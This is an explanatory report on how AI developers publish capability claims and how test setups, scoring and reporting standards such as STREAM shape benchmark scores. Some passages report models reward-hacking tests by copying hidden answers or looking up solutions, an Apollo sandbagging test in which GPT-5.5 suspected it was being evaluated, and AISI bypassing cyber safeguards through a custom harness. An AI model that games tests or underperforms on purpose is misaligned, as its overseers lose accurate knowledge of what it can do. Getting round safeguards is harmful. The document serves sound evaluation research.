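# Reporting Capability Claims about Frontier AI: What Should Be Published, by Whom and When

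## What a capability claim is and why its reporting is disputed

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can perform some kind of task. Companies that build large AI models make dozens of these claims when they release a model, and they usually back each one with a test result. Customers use these results to choose products, and governments and safety researchers use some of them to judge how dangerous a model might be. But a result depends largely on how the test was designed, and the company making the claim often runs the test itself. People disagree about how much the company should publish about the test, and how soon.

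OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows the problem. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The results table listed a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had run Astra with its own harness (the software around a model during a test), "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance".

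A reader could hardly have checked this on the day from OpenAI's post alone, which did not name the two settings in its footnote or give the score without them. OpenAI had explained the settings five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One keeps the model's private reasoning from each move to the next, and the other summarises a long session where the official harness would drop its oldest part. Most of the remaining information was available from the benchmark's owner, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reported scores of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, along with the cost of every run.

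Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a huge jump, but the more widely repeated comparison was 99.9% against 7.8%. The Next Web had itself printed those figures the day after launch, in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), and had told readers that nobody had independently reproduced any of the numbers, although ARC Prize had already done so for this result.

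Even a diligent reader could not have fully checked this result. ARC Prize keeps the games it scores on private, and it cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's setting carries from move to move. Yet this was one of the better documented rows in the table. Another row listed Astra at 4.2% on an internal test of hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the figure had dropped to 2% by the evening and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise and that it had made fixes to show its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the test's method in the longer technical document released with the model and told her that the document did not even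 include the number of test items. No outsider owns this test, so readers could not tell which figure was right.

### The terms

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret a score. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how few moves it needed compared with people, not the share of games it solved. This comparison depends on a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. ARC Prize tried its games on about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of moves among those who finished it.

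Elicitation is the effort that testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, settings and further training. A large part of that effort is the harness, or scaffold, which determines the model's tools, its memory, how often it may retry and when it has to stop. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Another setting is reasoning effort, roughly how much the model may think before it acts. OpenAI's launch table shows the best score at any effort for each test. This probably explains why the ARC-AGI-3 score was different in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, where Forlini noticed it was 98.6%. ARC Prize measured exactly 98.6% at the maximum effort and 99.9%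 two levels below it, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the first result with the second.

The right amount of elicitation depends on the claim. To show that a system can do something, OpenAI's playbook recommends the strongest credible setup. To show that one system beats another, it recommends a shared setup with the same tasks, scoring and budget. By that standard, the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can play these games efficiently when its memory works as it does in OpenAI's products, but presenting it beside Sol's 7.8% wrongly suggests a controlled comparison. In the playbook, which is advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to label any comparison between differently optimised setups as such, but three months later its own table carried only the footnote.

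Claims also tend to be broader than the scores they are based on. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but, in the same report, declined to call the model AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike much of the world.

A system card, also called a model card, model report or safety card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Much of it usually deals with safety, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

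### Where results appear

Capability claims first appear in the launch post, which the developer writes for customers and the press and publishes at the same time as the release or within hours of it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that such posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where the state of the art is established. The study examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in just one release, which leaves readers little to compare. Developers tend to put the methodology in footnotes or in another document. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its newest general model, Anthropic refers readers to the system card for methodology and discloses under the table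 that each company's score on one cybersecurity benchmark comes from different tasks.

The system card also comes from the developer, normally on release day, though some developers have published one late or not at all. Its contents can change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. For the nineteen days before that, anyone relying on the launch-day scores was using incorrect figures.

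Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models and write their own reports. They include METR and Apollo Research, which are private, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government. They can publish on release day only if the developer gave them access to the model beforehand, and their findings often first appear as a few pages in the developer's system card.

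A leaderboard is a ranking kept by a benchmark's owner or by a testing firm. An owner with early access to a model can post a score on launch day, as ARC Prize did for Astra. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately and labels each. It also runs a verification programme that certifies scores on hidden test data, and an academic panel audits the process. The audit is useful partly because five AI companies sponsor ARC Prize's work on ARC-AGI-3.

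Academic papers come last. Their authors, who may work at universities or companies, have to describe their methods well enough to satisfy reviewers. Baack and colleagues note that the main conferences usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline. Authors can post a preprint sooner, but the research also takes time, and the developer has often released a newer model by the time it is finished.

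### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. They suggested that every trained model should come with a short document stating what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works under different conditions. They worried most about models that perform worse for some groups of people than for others, a difference that a single average score hides. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls model cards the most widely adopted effort of their kind.

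In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report is often remembered as the moment when the field became secretive, which is fair with regard to how models are built. OpenAI was more open about testing. It explained in an appendix how it had run and graded the school and professional exams on which it reported scores, and it checked for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. A developer can disclose how it tested a model while keeping secret how it made the model.

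The longest cards today have little in common with Mitchell's short document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives its length as 319 pages. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic still did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training details. The chapter on general capabilities covers some fifty tests in 56 pages, about a page for each, and three of the coding benchmarks start on the same page. Anthropic took most of the scores for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. Sixteen days after release, it corrected its account of one benchmark, having described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the published scores. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction, but nobody outside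 the company could easily have caught the mistake, because the scores themselves were unaffected.

### The argument for publishing the method

The case for fuller reporting goes like this:

1. Nobody can interpret a score without knowing the setup that produced it.
2. At release, only the developer knows the whole setup.
3. People take important decisions at release or soon after.
4. Academic papers, which would describe the setup, arrive later than that.
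5. So the developer should publish the full method together with the result.

The claim that scores depend on setup is the best supported, and Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% already go a long way towards showing it. Developers do not always have a monopoly on knowledge of the setup, since ARC Prize knew at least as much about the ARC-AGI-3 runs as OpenAI told the public. But that monopoly is close to total for internal tests and for models that outsiders cannot use. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release generally, Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the closest public readers of system cards, wrote in *Claude Mythos*, "Yes, I am taking Anthropic's word for all of this." He did so because Anthropic had shown a number of real software bugs that the model had found, large technology and security firms were cooperating, and he thought a false claim would quickly backfire. These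 are reasons to trust the company, but they do not give a reader any way to check the test.

When a model is released, customers choose a supplier, and governments and the public judge whether the developer is being careful enough. McCaslin and colleagues emphasize open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the developer often cannot take back. A reader who learns six months later that a reassuring test was badly run can do little about it.

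Even if all four premises hold, they show only that somebody should make the setup available at release. The conclusion also requires that the developer do it, that the general public receive it and that nothing be left out, which takes further argument. McCaslin and colleagues themselves do not go that far. Where details are dangerous, they would let the developer withhold them from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Publishing the full method would also let readers find out that a test was poor, but would not make the test better.

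There are several objections to fuller reporting. It takes staff time just when teams are rushing to finish their tests, so it could delay a release or result in a careless document. A detailed account of how testers drew dangerous knowledge out of a model could help someone who wants that knowledge. Test questions that become public, or that a developer stores, can end up in the training of later models and spoil the test. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's data-retention rule because of this risk. A good harness is worth money, and a company that describes its own in full gives it to competitors. A developer that reports on itself also chooses which results to show, so even a complete account of the published tests can mislead. It could also cheat outright. McCaslin and colleagues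 give the example of Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated the emissions testing and data for its diesel cars.

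## How unreported details change a score

Two harness settings moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Besides the harness, testers choose which version of the model to run, how much computing it may use, which tasks to include, how to mark the answers and how to calculate the margin of error. Some of these choices barely matter on some tests, while others can halve or double a result, and readers usually cannot tell which case applies unless they know what the testers chose.

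### Model version

One name can cover several models. A developer saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and outside testers work with whichever copy the developer gives them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and tested them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and cross. After its first evaluation, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that centres on industrial equipment. A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reported that the newer checkpoint was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges from start to finish, including Cooling Tower. Anyone who quotes a Cooling Tower result for Mythos Preview therefore has to say which checkpoint produced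 it. A short label is enough, as in the results table of OpenAI's April 2025 launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which lists an earlier model as "GPT-4o (2024-11-20)".

### Elicitation and the harness

OpenAI explains in its playbook for outside evaluators that GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session and keeps what the task needs. A tester who leaves this feature out will underestimate the model.

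A harness can also contain other AI models, and their quality affects the score of the model under test. In tau-bench, a test of customer service, a second model plays the customer. GPT-4.1 scored 68.0% on the retail tasks when GPT-4o played the customer, and 73.6% when GPT-4.1 played the customer as well. The same change raised the score of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini by almost ten points. OpenAI believes the higher figures are the true ones, because GPT-4.1 follows its instructions as a customer more reliably. That is plausible, but a reader who compares a rival model's score with one of these figures needs to know which model played the customer.

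Feedback during the test can also change a score. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly, up to 999 times in one run. In half of the runs the harness only acknowledged each answer, and in the other half it reported whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it added 5.3 points without feedback and 7.5 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

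McFadyen and colleagues scored even the runs without feedback generously, counting a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot recognise the right answer among several will get results closer to the lower scores.

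### Budget and repeated attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write during a task. In an AISI cyber-range test, according to OpenAI's playbook, raising that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. The playbook doesn't include the two scores behind the 59% figure. If the first score was 20%, for example, the second could be about 32%, or 79% if the figure refers to percentage points.

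McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of budget on five other benchmarks, averaging over the same six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
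| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget increases range from about 1.4-fold for TerminalBench to more than 600-fold for HealthBench, so the rows do not rank the benchmarks by how much budget matters. HealthBench is the only clear case where extra budget hardly helps under this setup. TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models when the tokens ran out. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

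Part of that variation is between older and newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's private cyber tasks, newer models also kept gaining at high budgets, while older ones gained less. If this holds generally, testing at a small fixed budget understates the newest models' abilities most and makes progress between generations look slower than it is. A developer that raises the budget with each release without reporting it makes progress look faster than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget, and comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

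An evaluator can also spend a budget on repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. Both 20% and 89% accurately describe this model, but the higher figure is the relevant one if somebody can pick out the success, as a hacker can when a break-in works. A hacker would need five attempts on average, so at $30 an attempt a successful break-in would cost about $150. OpenAI suggests that reports give this expected cost per success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone who asks a model for medical advice, because they typically get one answer and cannot easily check it.

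Attempts on the same task are often far from independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts are no better than one on a task that a model always fails. In the extreme case, a model that averages 20% always solves one task in five and always fails the rest, so its best-of-ten score is also 20%. Converting between an average and a best-of-ten score therefore requires the results for each task. If a report omits the number of attempts, or whether the score is the average or the best of them, readers cannot choose between interpretations as far apart as 20% and 89%.

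### The set of tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1, but on only 477 of the problems, because the other 23 would not run on its computers.

If the model had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full 500 would have been 54.6% × 477 / 500, or 52.1%. If it had solved them all, the score would have been 56.7%. OpenAI reported the omission well, giving the lower figure and listing the 23 tasks by name. Other testers used other subsets. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and uses 484, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Epoch adds that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that OpenAI still used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic moved to the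 full 500 with Claude 4 and noted in its launch post for Claude Opus 4.1 that OpenAI's scores came from 477.

The possible distortion is larger at higher scores. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500. For comparison, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The real distortion is probably much smaller than these bounds, since OpenAI dropped the tasks for technical reasons and not because models failed them. But it could easily have reversed the order of two competitors a point or two apart on this benchmark, and few readers of a launch table would have known that the scores came from different sets of tasks.

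### The scoring rule

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress in a skill that matters for biological weapons. The models had to pick one correct answer from several. When SecureBio tested them in the format it recommends, which requires models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

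Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to illustrate an item on the STREAM checklist. They suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models. A ceiling at 59% would be odd, and OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain everything. OpenAI stated the format in the card but did not warn that it might hide a difference. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. The format also affects comparisons with people because, as Reed and colleagues note, SecureBio's human experts took the harder version. A model's single-answer score therefore looks too high beside theirs.

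When an AI model does the scoring, its grading mistakes affect the score. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the default grader, GPT-4o. OpenAI found that this grader often marked answers wrongly and tried a stronger one, o3-mini, which raised the score to 46.2%. GPT-4o's score rose more, so GPT-4.1's lead over it shrank from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI published both sets of results for consistency with the public leaderboard, but cited the 10.5-point lead near the top of its announcement.

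Even the method of extracting the answer from a model's output can change its score by several points. On the science benchmark GPQA, OpenAI used a model to extract the chosen option, where others use a simple text-matching rule. This changed GPT-4.1's score by less than a point but raised GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%. The results table lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, which looks like the score without model-based extraction. If so, about eight of the 20 points between the two models in that table are due to the extraction method.

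The treatment of cheating changes scores the most. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. To estimate a time horizon, METR runs each task six times and has reviewers look for reward hacks among the results. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's time horizon would have been roughly 13 hours with reward hacks counted as successes, but fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers excluded them.

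For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published what happens under each possible rule:

- Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives 11.3 hours (with a 95% interval from 5 to 40).
- Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Reporting only "11 hours" would still have hidden a 24-fold range. The standard method is defensible, because a model that copies the expected answer from hidden source code has not shown that it can do the work. But the method could also underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found the shortcut. METR thinks the wording of its own prompts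 and task instructions may affect how often models cheat, so a report should include that wording too.

### Confidence intervals and what they cover

All of the scores above also contain some luck, because a different set of similar questions would have given somewhat different results. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. The simplest textbook calculation gives a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 points, and a similar interval of 76% to 90% (1.96 standard errors either way). The Wilson formula, which accounts for scores being unable to exceed 100%, gives the network's figures.

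If one model scores 83% on a 100-question test and another scores 87%, their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. The second model's interval is 79% to 92% by the Wilson formula. Overlap alone does not prove that two scores are indistinguishable, but the difference here is 4 points, with a standard error of about 5. The evidence that the second model is better is slightly stronger if both models answered the same questions and the second got everything right that the first did, plus four more. Even then, when two equally good models differ on four questions, one of them will get all four right one time in eight. To separate 83% from 87% with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 600 questions for each model.

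This is why the missing item count for Astra's hallucination test mattered. Noise could easily produce the gap between 4.2% and 2% if the test had 100 items, but it would be a poor explanation if the test had 1,000.

The model that scored 87 did better on those hundred questions than the one that scored 83, but the difference may not hold on other questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, separates two quantities that a single score could represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Most readers want to know the generalized accuracy, since few of them plan to ask a model those particular hundred questions.

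The two need different margins of error. Suppose testers ask n questions and run each one k times. The variance of the average score is then

B/n + W/(n × k)

where B measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and W measures how much its results vary from run to run on the same question. For benchmark accuracy only the term with W counts, and testers can make it as small as they like by running the test more often. For generalized accuracy they need both terms, and only more questions will shrink the term with B.

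If a model scores 83% on 100 questions over ten runs and has an 83% chance of getting each question right, the standard error is about 1.2 points for both benchmark and generalized accuracy. But if it always gets the same 83 right and the same 17 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, while its generalized accuracy is as uncertain as after a single run, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Real tests can be closer to either case. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, mentions two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions, while the reverse was true on questions about logical fallacies.

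Evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without making clear whether it means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. An interval calculated from a simple average over the questions suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a developer could truthfully announce a significant lead that might not hold on new questions. The paper proposes a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In trials with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals, though it requires more assumptions.

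These intervals account only for chance in which questions were drawn. They assume the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, which is rarely true, and they leave out the effects of harness, budget and grader. A two-point margin around Astra's 62.7% would have given readers no sign of the 99.9%.

### Checks on whether the test worked

Even when a tester reports every setting, the test may have measured the wrong thing. Under OpenAI's playbook, reports should describe how the evaluators looked for several known problems, including reward hacking, and what they did about the cases they found.

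Contamination inflates scores. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or reference solutions word for word, and Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. This is strong evidence that the models had already seen some of the material. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores, so readers cannot simply subtract the effect.

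Models can also look up answers during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A reader therefore needs to know which files and websites the model could open, as well as what was in its training data.

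Broken tasks mostly push scores down. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one task require a specific function name that the task description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. That 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

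OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. A model can pass some broken tasks because their tests are too thin to catch an incomplete fix. It may have passed others by a lucky guess or from memory. Estimates of how many tasks have thin tests also depend on the reviewer, with human reviewers finding them in 9.4% of the benchmark and OpenAI's automated review in 4.1%.

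A score also depends on how refusals are counted. If a model declines 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers may care about the 60%. But the 60% understates how much the model could help a criminal who gets around its safeguards, and even the 75% may mislead if the model refused the most dangerous questions. In its playbook, OpenAI asks for the number of answers affected by refusals. Testers can also ask the developer for a version that refuses less, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

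Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest of these problems to rule out. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI cites this as an example of good reporting, and it is one, since the scores alone would have suggested no problem. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave well for that reason. The result is therefore mild evidence against sandbagging in GPT-5.5, and it does not establish how the model would behave if it didn't suspect such a test.

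### What each kind of claim needs

Besides claims about capability and comparisons between systems, OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 covers claims about safeguards, and it lists the evidence that each kind requires:

| Claim | Setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools, elicitation guidance, effort allowed, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
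| Controlled comparison: one system beats another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a standard set fixed beforehand | The shared setup, cost or token efficiency, and known limitations |
| Safeguard performance: the protections hold against a given kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack that such an attacker could mount | Which safeguards were on, what behaviour the testers sought, how they attacked, with what harness and with how much effort |

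The division is useful because the same omission affects the claims in each row differently. A small budget does little harm in a comparison if both models get the same one and the report states its size, although it may hide an advantage that appears only in longer runs. But a small budget can invalidate a claim that a model cannot do something.

Comparing models is also harder than it looks from the table. Developers train their models to work with particular tools, so any shared harness will suit some models better than others. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as one possible shared harness for coding tests, and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex when they test OpenAI's models. That request makes sense because many people use OpenAI's models that way, but using Codex to compare rival companies could well give OpenAI an advantage. The playbook's other option,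 a small standard set of harnesses, is fairer but costs more. METR does something like this for its time horizons, and when it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models.

Readers of a safeguard test most need to know how much effort the attackers put in. AISI's experts bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a technique that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the technique into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Testers who only typed requests into a chat window might have found the same safeguards effective. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more time and money than any realistic attacker can make a safeguard look weaker than it would be in use.

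## Reporting standards and how far developers meet them

Several groups have listed the details that should accompany a test result. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most useful for judging developers, because researchers have used it to grade real system cards. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think they could extend it to cyberattacks and other subjects fairly easily, but they don't consider it sufficient for other types of test, such as experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people with laboratory work.

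They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had already used on developers' reports, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would be alarming or reassuring, and what a question looks like |
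| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and in what format, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they drew out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its margin of error, and the results under other conditions |
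| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why nobody compared them and what serves as a yardstick instead |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long it had to consider the results |

Under threat relevance, a developer has to name the kind of attacker and weapon it is worried about, and the ability that would help the attacker. It also has to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice quiz about laboratory troubleshooting. Because the quiz is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model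 has it, and the developer would have to test further.

Of the nine criteria on test construction, three concern human graders and three concern AI graders. A developer that uses an AI grader has to name the model, because AI graders tend to favour answers from their own model family. It also has to report whether anyone checked the AI grader's grades. In another invented example, three microbiologists check them by regrading a random tenth of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate with the AI grader's at about 0.8.

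Elicitation has only three criteria, but a mistake in it can invalidate everything else. If the safeguards were on, the model may have scored low only because it refused to answer. But switching them off does not always give the highest score. In OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the one without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages the model a little. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

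The performance criteria include results under alternative conditions, and the sample table for this criterion shows why. An imaginary model averages 47.3% in the standard setup and reaches 63.7% with extra scaffolding, longer limits and the best of five attempts. A developer that had set a threshold of 60% would reach opposite conclusions from these two results, and by reporting only one, it would decide which conclusion the reader reached.

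The developer can use a human baseline or explain why it did not. Comparing a model only with earlier models is risky, because each can look only slightly more capable than the last while the whole series becomes dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues call this a ratcheting effect. If people took the test, the report should give their number, qualifications, time limit, tools and pay. Pay matters because poorly motivated experts score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

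The last category covers how the developer gets from scores to a decision. The developer has to state its conclusion and the evidence that would have overturned it, and predict how much better the model might do in the next three to six months. It also has to disclose any notable disagreement within its safety team and how much time the team had to consider the results.

### How the grading works

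A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Half a point requires everything on a minimum list, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers and which tools it had. A full point also requires the limits on time or tokens, the sampling settings and how the testers developed their prompts. Graders apply the first five categories to each test and the sixth to the report as a whole.

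McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion. This seems too strict, because leaving out the number of questions does much more harm than leaving out a forecast. Each omission loses one point, so a list of a report's gaps is more informative than its total score.

STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for a poor test by describing it honestly, or score close to zero for an excellent one described in a single line. A high grade means readers have enough information to judge the test. It doesn't mean the model is safe, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it that way.

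The information also has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the developer leaves them out of its system card, the developer gets no credit for them. Grades can therefore understate how much information is public. The rule is still reasonable, since few readers of a system card will look up a dozen papers to find what it leaves out.

### The audit of three system cards

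In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests and recorded a reason for each grade. Only one analyst did the first grading of the Gemini card, for lack of time. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

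The best-reported test in OpenAI's card, on laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19. The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, the six criteria on graders and the three on human participants do not apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, which leaves 19.

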